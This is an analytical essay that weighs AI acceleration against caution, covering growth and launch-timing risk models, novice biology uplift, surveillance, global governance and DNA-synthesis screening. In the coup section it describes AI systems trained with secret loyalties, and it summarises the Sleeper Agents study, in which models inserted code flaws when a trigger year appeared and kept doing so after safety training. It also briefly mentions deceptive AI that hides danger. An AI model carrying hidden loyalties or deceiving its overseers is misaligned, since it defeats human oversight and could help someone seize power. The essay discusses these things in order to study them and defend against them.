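In their simulation, year 1 is 1949 and today's annual risk is 0.1%, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. The risk keeps rising for about another 25 years. Civilisation's chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and suddenly advancing technology by ten years would raise that by 0.7 percentage points. A one-time risk of just over 1% from the leap itself would cancel the gain.

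A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner Returns to X-Risk and Growth* objected that stagnation might be better if the risk is low now and the peak ahead is very high. The simulation's figures partly support this objection. A society that stagnated at a risk of 0.1% a year would take about 430 years to accumulate the 35% risk that the growing society faces over its whole future. Stagnation eventually becomes riskier, but people who care mainly about the next few centuries might prefer it.

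### What the growth model assumes

Co-accelerationists mainly doubt that society will respond as the planner does. In the simulation, potential consumption grows by 2% a year, but in the long run people let their actual consumption grow by only 0.8%. After a century at those rates, the share they consume would fall by about 70%. Nothing like this is happening now. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that people spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, but they think this figure greatly understates the effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and of protections that also prevent smaller disasters.

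They also give an example in which faster progress raises the total risk. Suppose protections improve with time, however fast technology advances, so that the annual risk after *t* years is *A* / (1 + *t*)², where *A* is the level of technology. If technology grows slowly enough, the annual risks add up to a finite total and civilisation may survive. If it grows faster than linearly, the total grows without limit and catastrophe is certain. This is close to Nielsen's worry that institutions adapt at their own pace while AI speeds up the discovery of threats.

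2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, summarises the model as "growth builds its own seatbelts", at least when policymakers and institutions respond rationally. The comparison is a poor one because, according to Nielsen, many carmakers opposed seat belt laws for a long time. The response might also fail if AI systems run the economy, a case that *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers. If people fix the systems' values before anyone realises that rising consumption adds to the danger, the systems may underestimate the risk and do too little to reduce it.

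Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge most of this. They say that slowing down would reduce the total risk only if policy failed badly and for a long time, but they also cite work by Shulman and Thornley that finds current policy far from optimal. They write that their model is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, because growth reduces risk in the model largely by bringing about severe regulation sooner. They add that their paper does not support Andreessen if he believes that society should never give up much consumption for safety.

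The result also applies only if all technology speeds up evenly. A company that makes AI more capable may speed up attacks, defences and medicine by different amounts, and does little to speed up treaties.

A later part of the paper assumes that the danger comes from the steps. If society doubles its speed, the annual risk is multiplied by 2^*ζ*, where *ζ* (zeta) measures how much worse it is to do several new things at once. If *ζ* is 1, the annual risk doubles but the time halves, so the total risk stays the same. If *ζ* is 2, the annual risk quadruples and the total doubles. Even then, a planner who is already spending on safety can make speed worthwhile, but only because some protections, such as testing sewage for new diseases, cover many experiments at once, unlike safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

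For AI, *ζ* is probably above 1 if people need to find the faults in one generation of systems before they build the next. Faster development reduces the risk that builds up each year, but not the risk that comes from each step, because people still have to take every step. *AI acceleration*, an article in favour of speed from the newsletter Faster, Please!, considers only the annual risk when it argues that if developing AI safely takes ten steps, people are exposed to less risk by taking them in five years than in 20. The article also reports Aschenbrenner's own warning, from a separate work, that countries racing each other through a rapid rise in AI capability would run extreme risks.

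In the revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high. They argue that faster growth can increase both consumption and safety up to that rate, but beyond it people have to choose between the two. This leaves open whether AI companies have already passed that rate.

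### How much risk the benefits would justify

Speed might be worth some extra risk if the benefits were large enough. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), who later estimated what society should spend on safety, asked how much extinction risk people should accept for AI's potential benefits.

In his first model, AI raises consumption by *g* = 10% a year but brings an annual extinction risk *δ*. People should keep using it until

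*v* = *g* / *δ*

where *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6, since a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer they have more to lose, so *v* rises and at some point they should stop.

How soon they should stop depends on a number *γ* (gamma), which describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At *γ* = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. At *γ* = 2 or more, wellbeing has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can lift. With an annual extinction risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

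| *γ* | Years of AI-driven growth | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the annual risk is 2% instead, people should stop at once in all three cases, because *g* / *δ* is then 5 and their lives are already worth more than that. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures to illustrate the trade-off.

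His second model replaces the annual risk with a one-time step risk that people face when they adopt AI. It also lets AI cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. The table shows the largest step risk worth taking.

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

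When *γ* is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies little risk. Longer lives justify far more, because extra years do not lose value the way extra wealth does. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds the annual death rate, also 1%, so halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%. That makes the future worth a third more, and a one-in-four chance of losing it would cancel the gain.

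Giving more weight to the future can push the answer either way. If AI brings only wealth, people who barely discount the future should accept less risk, since they have more to lose. Jones finds that if AI also lengthens lives, they should accept a step risk of more than 90%, because so many future people would benefit. Anyone who finds that absurd has reason to distrust how the model adds up lives. In the model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which Jones says many people would dispute.

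Accelerationists who want to use Jones's model should therefore emphasize cures over growth. Even that argument is limited, because Jones compares using AI with not using it and leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow pauses. In August 2025 Houlden corrected an error in the code and found that pausing can be the best choice.

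### When to launch

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about whether to wait before developing it. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die in surgery but will die without it, and about 170,000 people die every day while humanity waits. Bostrom considers only the interests of people already alive.

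In his simplest case, people alive today have 40 years left on average. Superintelligence would give them the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for the rest of their lives, or about 1,400 more years. If it kills everyone with probability *x*, launching it lengthens the average life as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97%. The figure depends on the promise of very long lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

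But people do not have to choose between now and never. Suppose the risk starts at *p*₀ and safety work reduces it at a rate *r*. Let *m*₀ be the present yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Bostrom finds that the best time to wait is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or no time at all if this comes out negative. His formula gives the following waits.

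| Risk if people launch now | Safety work cuts the risk by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

People should wait longest when the danger is great and safety work makes moderate progress. Waiting is usually pointless if safety work makes almost no progress, and if progress is very fast, they soon have most of the benefit. If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, however high it was at the start.

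Bostrom argues that people who care less about the distant future should prefer a later launch, because centuries of extra life are worth less to them. The better life would be after the launch, the shorter the wait should usually be. The old, the ill and the poor have less to lose, so their interests favour an earlier launch.

He also argues that researchers will learn most just after they have a system ready to launch, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause for some months or a few years. He warns that a pause can backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it would do more good. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, AI may advance suddenly when it ends.

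This advice is uncomfortable for co-accelerationists, who want to use the years before the AI system exists for safety work outside it. The safety work Bostrom describes mostly concerns the system itself, and testing a finished model does not advance outside work such as cleaning the air in schools.

Much of the case for launching superintelligence soon comes from counting the ordinary deaths that would occur during a delay. Suppose instead that people wanted only to maximise humanity's chance of survival, and that superintelligence would end an extinction risk of 0.1% a year. By Binder's rule, with safety improving by 10% a year, they should launch when the step risk has fallen to about 0.9%. From a starting risk of 50%, they would wait 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's model. Two people who agree on every forecast can therefore differ by nearly three decades on when to launch, if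 one gives priority to people alive now and the other to humanity's survival.

Bostrom set that second perspective aside for later work. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers and says that other important factors would help decide the best timing overall. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He holds this view even though, at 58, he should by Bostrom's reckoning be more willing than most to hurry.

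These results depend on someone being able to respond to risk, except in the simplest growth model, which assumes that technology eventually becomes safe by itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner buys more safety as society grows richer. Jones's planner can stop using AI after four and a half years. Bostrom's decision-maker can hold back a finished superintelligence for as long as the formula requires, though Bostrom stresses that nobody has this control in reality. If companies race and nobody can stop them, none of the calculations describes what people will do.

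### Are there recipes for ruin to find?

The step risk depends partly on whether recipes for ruin exist and whether AI makes them easier to discover. One argument against their existence is that chance would already have produced them. Water molecules have been colliding in the oceans for billions of years, so if a seed crystal of ice-nine were possible, one should have formed by now. Nielsen finds this only partly reassuring, because even a fairly simple crystal that a person could design might be too unlikely to form by chance.

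The nearest thing to a precedent happened about 2.4 billion years ago. Some bacteria had evolved a form of photosynthesis that gave off oxygen, which spread through the atmosphere and probably poisoned much of the life then on Earth. This shows that a self-spreading process can transform a planet, but the change was slow, and we can learn little from it about whether anyone could start such a process with few resources.

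If recipes exist, AI still has to find them, and Nielsen names three obstacles: some problems are too hard even for a superintelligence, some discoveries need expensive equipment, and some need experiments. Where scientists already have an accurate theory, AI could get a long way by reasoning alone, as the inventors of public-key cryptography did. Nobody can work out how the human body functions by reasoning alone, because it was shaped by evolutionary accidents whose results have to be observed. AI might therefore find a dangerous weakness in encryption much sooner than a recipe for a new disease, although it already designs proteins by learning from earlier experiments.

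Nielsen says people are relying on at least one of four hopes: that no recipes exist, that AI cannot find them, that safeguards will keep them from users, or that nobody who learns one will be willing and able to use it. If each hope had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all four would fail about 6% of the time. But the hopes are not independent, since a system clever enough to find a recipe might also explain it well enough for an amateur to follow.

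### Novices in the laboratory

The best direct test of whether AI helps amateurs is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work alone on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. The developers' safety filters for dangerous requests were off.

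Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. Even that difference could plausibly have been due to chance, although it was clearer among people who attended nearly every session. People with the models also had higher completion rates at 21 of 22 stages. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

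Accelerationists can fairly cite this against claims based on written tests, in which models had outperformed experts. It is weaker evidence that AI adds no danger, because only nine people finished and the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also did not test how much AI helps trained biologists, who might gain more from it. But it made the work easier in one respect than it would be for a terrorist, because Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory.

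The participants used the leading models of mid-2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. Hong and colleagues conclude that researchers need to keep checking biological risk in real laboratories as models improve and people get better at using them.

### Why the evidence stays thin

Estimates of the step risk vary far more than estimates of the other inputs. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% without a strong response from governments, while most AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave less than a 10% chance of an outcome that bad. In the worked example, 25 years of annual risk came to about 2.4 percentage points. If the step risk of going fast is anywhere near MIRI's figure and the example's other figures are right, the annual risk is small enough to ignore.

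Nielsen dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because it treats the outcome as something to predict, when people's choices will largely decide it. He has heard people at AI companies use it fatalistically. The same objection applies to any model that takes the step risk as given, since the people who build the system can raise or lower that risk.

Better evidence may not bring the estimates closer together, because of what Nielsen calls persuasion paradoxes. Anyone who publishes a workable route to extinction creates the danger, so the people who know the most should withhold details, and critics then dismiss them as vague. Nobody can give examples of routes that only a superintelligence could find. And a convincing argument would lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts. If someone in the early 1940s had proved that an atomic bomb would set the atmosphere on fire, governments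 would probably not have built one.

These problems would arise whether the danger was real or imaginary, so the lack of a concrete example doesn't prove that there is no danger. An accelerationist may reply that this makes the claim impossible to refute. That is partly right, and it is a reason to give more weight to things people can measure, such as what novices can do in a laboratory or how often safeguards fail. Governments can also test such claims by letting a few trusted experts examine the dangerous details in private, though the rest of the public would then have to take the experts' word.

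### Would small accidents help?

Cappelen and colleagues suggested that safety work could make the first disaster worse by delaying it. *PauseAI and E/Acc Should Switch Sides*, a forum post that its author disowned in its closing lines, applies a similar idea to politics. It argues that visible disasters, such as the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, turn the public against a technology in a way that statistics do not. It concludes that accelerationists should accept safety rules now, because a catastrophe could lead to decades of restriction, and that people who want a pause should stop preventing small accidents.

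The advice to accelerationists is sensible, and Leicht gave them much the same warning. But the advice to the other side is bad, because nobody can choose how large the first accident will be, and even a small one can kill people. People may also draw the wrong lesson from small accidents, since one of the post's own concerns is AI systems that deceive people and show no clear sign of danger until it is too late. A company that fixes ordinary faults after each accident could end up with a product that looks safe but has a deeper problem that nobody has noticed.

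The nuclear example is also less encouraging than it looks. According to the post, nuclear power is statistically safer than fossil fuels, so the public may have made itself less safe by turning against it. One commenter pointed out that all three accidents happened in the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and that an arms race works differently. Likewise, a disaster with a commercial chatbot might lead to strict rules for chatbots while armies kept developing their own systems.

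## Does caution lead to tyranny?

A government that imposed strict AI rules on companies but exempted its own army would gain power over everyone else. Accelerationists fear that safety regulation in general will have this effect, and co-accelerationists partly share this fear. Nielsen says they take seriously both the damage that overly strong regulators can do and "the potential for tyranny".

Caution could lead to tyranny by at least four routes:

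- Officials could grant or refuse licences in order to punish critics and rivals.
- Large companies could win over the regulator and use it to keep competitors out.
- Governments could watch everybody in order to enforce limits on dangerous technology.
- Countries could create a world authority to stop dangerous research, and then find that nobody can leave it.

A country could go a long way down one of these routes without starting on the others.

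### Licences as a weapon

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against limiting who may have powerful AI. They call such limits "nonproliferation", which includes licences to build or distribute powerful models, export controls, and bans on models that anyone can download. They expect AI to spread through society much as earlier technologies did, and they regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned machines as speculative.

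Such limits are hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. A government would need harsher and harsher measures to keep them working. The limits would also leave fewer companies in the market. If thousands of products ran on one company's model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit all of them, much as worms spread through computers running Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. And if somebody leaked the model, people who had relied on the limits would have few other defences.

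Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, meaning a society's ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They would help defenders adopt AI, protect whistleblowers and the free press, and divide oversight among several regulators. They admit that this depends on what AI becomes, because containing a superintelligence might require concentrating control over AI, whereas spreading control is the better response to ordinary misuse and abuse of power. They doubt that a compromise would work, so they would cautiously make AI more widely available and stay ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so anyone who expects superintelligence soon has good reason to reject that advice.

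They also appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Decelerationists can reply that a company that builds superintelligence exposes everyone to a risk on the basis of its own controversial belief that the risk is acceptable. The principle is a good reason to demand public justification, but it doesn't show which side has to provide it.

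Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) sets out three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of a harm that has not yet happened, it falls on people who would not cause the harm themselves, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these marks a policy has, the stronger its justification should be. They fear that governments that start by licensing models could end up deciding what research people may publish, and they ask supporters of such controls to say in advance where they would stop.

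Their own examples suggest that a slide toward tyranny can stop. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteed access to private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and later executive action undid these controls. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein drafted a ban on any online information about making bombs, but the law that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. In both cases, the country had courts and legislators able to refuse such measures.

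### Companies that welcome rules

Andreessen worries about companies as well as officials. In *Why AI Will Save the World* he recalls that sincere Baptists campaigned for Prohibition while bootleggers made money from it. In the AI debate, he argues, the Baptists are people who honestly fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a small cartel of approved AI suppliers from start-ups and open-source rivals.

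Licensing can favour large companies over small ones. Suppose a licence costs $20 million in tests and paperwork for each model. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of it on the licence, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. A regulator can reduce this disadvantage by exempting small models, as the draft halt agreement does, but then it has to prevent large companies from writing the exemptions.

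Much of the industry's lobbying has opposed safety regulation, though. Andreessen's own firm helped fund Leading the Future, the super PAC that attacked the sponsor of New York's AI safety law. Anthropic did support a safety law in California, as the bootlegger story predicts, but a company that feared its own products would have done the same. Companies may also gain influence without a regulator through what Nielsen calls "safety capture", in which they try to convince the public that they are capable stewards of safety and that the important work happens inside their offices.

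### The vulnerable world hypothesis

People who favour caution discuss the surveillance route fairly openly, largely because of Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

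Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He uses this term for a world where states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% lasting more than a decade.

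| Danger | Example | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| A small group can cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs that are easy to make | Policing that stops nearly every attempt beforehand |
| Powerful states gain by striking first | Nuclear weapons that allow a safe first strike | Global governance |
| Many people gain a little from an act that is ruinous in total | A much worse form of global warming | Global governance and enforceable regulation |
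| A technology does catastrophic harm by accident | A bomb test that ignites the atmosphere | More caution, if everyone who follows is cautious too |

To show why small groups matter, Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard discovers how to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could not warn other physicists without spreading the secret. If the government closed every physics department, people would wonder why, and some would work out the reason. The government might try to confiscate glass and batteries, but only after bombs had started destroying cities.

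Changing people's motives would not help much. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a given technology. It might take one or many thousands. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of willing attackers would cut the risk by only about 5% or 10%. If the uncertainty is spread evenly over four factors of ten, halving covers about 0.3 of one factor. It would therefore prevent devastation in about 7.5% of cases.

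He therefore turns to surveillance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a "freedom tag", fitted with cameras and microphones, around the neck. AI examines the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or dispatch the police. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP.

Even an accurate system of this kind would accuse many innocent people. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if that were easy, which is at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly accused one person in 1,000 each year, it would accuse about eight million innocent people, or 1,000 for every would-be attacker. Bostrom thinks that after a few cities were destroyed, the public might accept locking up 100 innocent people for every plotter.

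Bostrom says nobody should be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true or recommend building the Panopticon. He says his argument gives one reason for surveillance and global governance, which people must weigh against the dangers. The more probable the hypothesis, the stronger that reason is. He warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority control every part of life, and that people who felt watched might become bland and guarded.

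### What critics answer

The forum essay *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* tentatively argues that worldwide real-time surveillance would make totalitarianism more likely, including a kind that lasts indefinitely. Another critique, *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, describes Bostrom's plan as a one-size-fits-all antidote. A commenter objected that Bostrom discusses the downsides and would agree that totalitarianism is an enormous risk. That defence is fair, but Bostrom leaves others to weigh the downsides against the benefits, and the camps are divided over how to do so.

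Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, so a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole desert alight, though Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations. The inhabitants would discover the danger only by learning more chemistry, and by then anyone could start the fire. Still, Nielsen thinks people should consider Bostrom's solution only if the hypothesis is very probably true and a catastrophic technology is close.

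Bostrom answers that a surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a dangerous method could spread online within hours. He suggests that governments could build the system and leave it mostly unused, but concedes that even an idle system would make oppression more likely.

A more practical objection is that the people watching might not understand what they see. Nielsen imagines a 19th-century general who visits the Manhattan Project in 1945. The general would see that something important was going on, but not why anyone wanted to process uranium on such an enormous scale. Nielsen adds that in the Second World War the German high command knew of Britain's radar stations but did not realize how important they were. A black ball is by definition something new, so freedom officers might watch a person make one and see nothing wrong. Surveillance could then lead to tyranny and still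 fail to protect people.

### A government that nobody can leave

Bostrom's other remedy, global governance, worries accelerationists even more. Bostrom himself warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress", because the regime might never allow experiments that could show a better way.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the fullest version of this argument in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Twentieth-century totalitarian states often softened after a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did after Stalin and China after Mao. Their subjects and officials could also see that people lived better in other countries. Under a world government, there would be no other country to compare with or escape to, and technology that extended a dictator's life might remove the problem of succession. Caplan guessed at a 5% chance that a totalitarian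 world government would arise within 1,000 years and last at least another 1,000. His guess was 0.1% if the number of countries did not fall, and 25% if it fell to one.

Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook and a co-founder of the data-analysis company Palantir, put a similar fear in religious terms. In four lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he argued that the Antichrist would win power over the world by talking constantly about catastrophe and promising peace and safety. According to press reports based on recordings, he said such a figure today would be someone who wants to stop science, and gave Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples. Without the theology, his argument is the old observation that rulers use emergencies to gain power. They can do so whether the emergency is real or invented, so the observation doesn't help anyone decide which dangers to ignore.

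Andreessen argues that AI is only mathematics and code, which anyone can learn, so stopping its spread would take a world government that controlled every computer. This argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against limits on the largest training runs, which need thousands of scarce chips. The argument will grow stronger if training keeps getting cheaper.

An agreement does not have to create a world government. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets countries withdraw. That protects them from a world authority, but it also let North Korea announce its withdrawal in 2003 and test a bomb three years later. People who design a treaty on superintelligence would face the same tradeoff, because letting countries leave would reduce the danger of tyranny but also weaken the protection against anyone determined to build it.

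Nielsen finds it ironic that Andreessen calls AI safety authoritarian, given that he was an early investor in Facebook and has sat on its board since 2008. Critics say something similar about Thiel, who invested in Palantir, because police forces and intelligence agencies use its software. These investments don't refute either man's argument, but they do show that companies can build powerful surveillance tools without safety regulators demanding them.

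### Tyranny without regulation

A lack of limits on AI could also lead to tyranny. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the fact that a coup needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. A coup attempt by hardliners in Moscow in August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because troops would not attack the crowd around the Russian parliament. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove the protection that such refusals provide.

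Davidson and colleagues describe three mechanisms:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state or a company's leader deploys AI systems that obey that one person, and gradually replaces people who might refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Somebody who helps to build an AI system trains it to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If armies and ministries then adopt it, that person controls them without their knowledge.
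- **Exclusive access.** A small group has far better AI than anyone else and uses it to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computer systems.

There is some evidence that a secret loyalty could survive safety training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is far from showing that someone could use such a model to carry out a coup, however, and a conspirator would also have to get past everyone else who checked the system.

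Davidson and colleagues want developers to make AI systems obey the law and refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders audit the systems for hidden loyalties, and to share powerful capabilities among several institutions. Some of these measures need regulators, because start-ups, and especially generals, have little reason to invite an auditor.

But caution also risks creating exclusive access. If a government licensed only two companies, or countries ran a single monitored project as the draft halt agreement suggests, a handful of people would control the strongest systems. Buterin stresses decentralisation for much the same reason. The risk of a coup therefore supports checks on whoever has powerful AI and counts against any safety plan that gives a few people unchecked control of it.

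### Provably beneficial surveillance

Nielsen looks for an alternative to both catastrophe and a police state. He asks whether people could design surveillance that prevents catastrophes while preserving or increasing freedom, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He uses "provably" to mean with very strong guarantees, some of which could be mathematical, while the rest would have to come from practical safeguards.

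He sees it as an extension of search warrants and the separation of powers, which let the state investigate people but limit how it does so. He also notes that most surveillance agencies developed with little outside oversight and no competition, so designers have hardly begun to try alternatives. Apple has far more information about him than the East German secret police had about a typical citizen, yet he has seen much less abuse by technology companies than he would have predicted in 2000. This is only mildly reassuring, because Apple does not have the state's power to arrest him.

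His best example is synthetic DNA, which laboratories make to order from a list of DNA letters the customer sends. In 2024, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) made roughly 80% of it. They had voluntarily agreed to compare orders with a database of dangerous pathogens and to check who their customers were. They kept records for at least eight years and had no duty to delete or encrypt them. Those records reveal a good deal about customers' research, so spies or hackers might want them.

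SecureDNA, a collaboration that has built a prototype, encrypts the comparison. In simplified form, the method works like this:

1. The laboratory's computer cuts the order into short pieces. A public procedure turns each piece *x* into a number H(*x*) that is hard to turn back into DNA.
2. The computer raises the number to a secret random power *r* and sends the result to several independent key holders.
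3. Each key holder raises it to a secret power of their own (*k*₁, *k*₂ and so on) and returns it.
4. The computer multiplies the answers together and removes *r*. This leaves H(*x*)^*k*, where *k* is the sum of the key holders' secrets.
5. A database contains the dangerous sequences in the same scrambled form. If the two scrambled numbers match, the system flags the order.

The key holders cannot read what they receive, because they do not know *r*. The database's operators see only scrambled numbers. A thief who stole the list would need the key holders' help to decode it by trying known viruses. SecureDNA also limits how many queries each machine can make, so nobody can reconstruct the list by trying one sequence after another.

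| Who | What they can see | What stays hidden from them |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory that makes the DNA | The customer's order, and whether the system flagged it | The list of dangerous sequences |
| The key holders | Scrambled numbers | The order and the list |
| The people who run the database | Scrambled numbers, and whether they match | The order |

With this method, the laboratory still sees the order, because it needs the sequence to make the DNA. Other researchers have suggested that laboratories also keep encrypted records. If a new disease appeared, an independent authority could use a special key, rather like a search warrant, to find out whether anyone had ordered its DNA, and everyone else's orders would stay unread.

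### What encrypted screening misses

Encryption protects privacy but does not make screening better at detecting dangerous orders. Nielsen says people can easily evade the simple screening that IGSC members use. Asimov Press adds that a longer list would flag many harmless orders and still miss toxins from organisms nobody has studied. Changes that make an existing organism more dangerous are the hardest to catch. If AI can design a pathogen that resembles nothing on the list, encrypted screening will miss it, although a stored record might later help identify who ordered it.

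The system also has to cover enough laboratories. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates in *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* that roughly 80% of commercial providers would have to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully. The IGSC's 80% is a share of DNA production rather than of providers, so it does not show that the world has reached this target. Christine Wormuth, who heads the nonprofit NTI, signed an open letter asking US policymakers to make screening mandatory.

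Benchtop machines that make DNA may let customers avoid the companies altogether. SecureDNA expects these machines to contact the key holders over the internet, where an attacker might take the system down. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* says modern cryptography could allow central screening even for offline machines.

People would still have to trust those who run the system. If the key holders conspired with the people who run the database, they could test guesses about customers' orders, and so could hackers who broke into both groups' computers. Abuse by the people who write the list would be even harder to notice, because outsiders cannot inspect a secret list. A government could add a harmless sequence from a foreign company's new drug to the list and find out which laboratories received orders for it. Outsiders could catch that abuse if the list were public, but attackers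 could also use the list to learn which viruses to study. Kevin Esvelt's group at the MIT Media Lab wants to screen every order, ideally without disclosing what it is looking for.

Defenders can also become attackers. In 2001, letters containing anthrax sent to American media and political offices killed five people. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax expert at a US army biodefence laboratory who had helped with the investigation.

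DNA screening is also an unusually easy case. Screeners answer a narrow question about a physical product that relatively few companies make. Preventing every recipe for ruin would mean recognising dangerous work in laboratories, workshops and computers of all kinds. In 2026 Nielsen also mentioned nuclear inspections in which an inspector could confirm a fact about a warhead without learning its design. He is still looking for general principles, and he answers "Not with current understanding" to his own question of whether surveillance can protect people without relying on trusted authorities.

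He calls it an idea of last resort but thinks people should work on it anyway. Societies already add surveillance after each crisis, often designed by the police or other powerful bodies. That is a good reason to prepare better designs, but co-accelerationists cannot count on the idea to make a dangerous technology safe until somebody has such a design.

### The record of nuclear regulation

Andreessen's favourite example of excessive caution is civilian nuclear power, and the case that caution did harm there is fairly strong. Kharecha and Hansen (2013) estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009, so more of it would probably have saved more lives. Our World in Data estimates that coal kills several hundred times as many people as nuclear power for the same amount of electricity, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima.

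It is less clear how much of the blame belongs to regulators. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) found that "soft" factors such as the supervision of labour caused more than half of the rise in American costs from 1976 to 1987. The cost of the building that contains the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules caused only part of that increase. A critic of regulation can answer that rules also create some of the soft costs, because workers wait for inspectors and redo work that fails inspection. The benefits of regulation are also hard to measure, since nobody knows how many accidents it prevented.

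The history of nuclear regulation is evidence that caution can be expensive, but hardly any evidence that it leads to tyranny. American regulators may have slowed the building of reactors, but the United States did not become a tyranny as a result. France also regulated nuclear power and still came to get most of its electricity from it.

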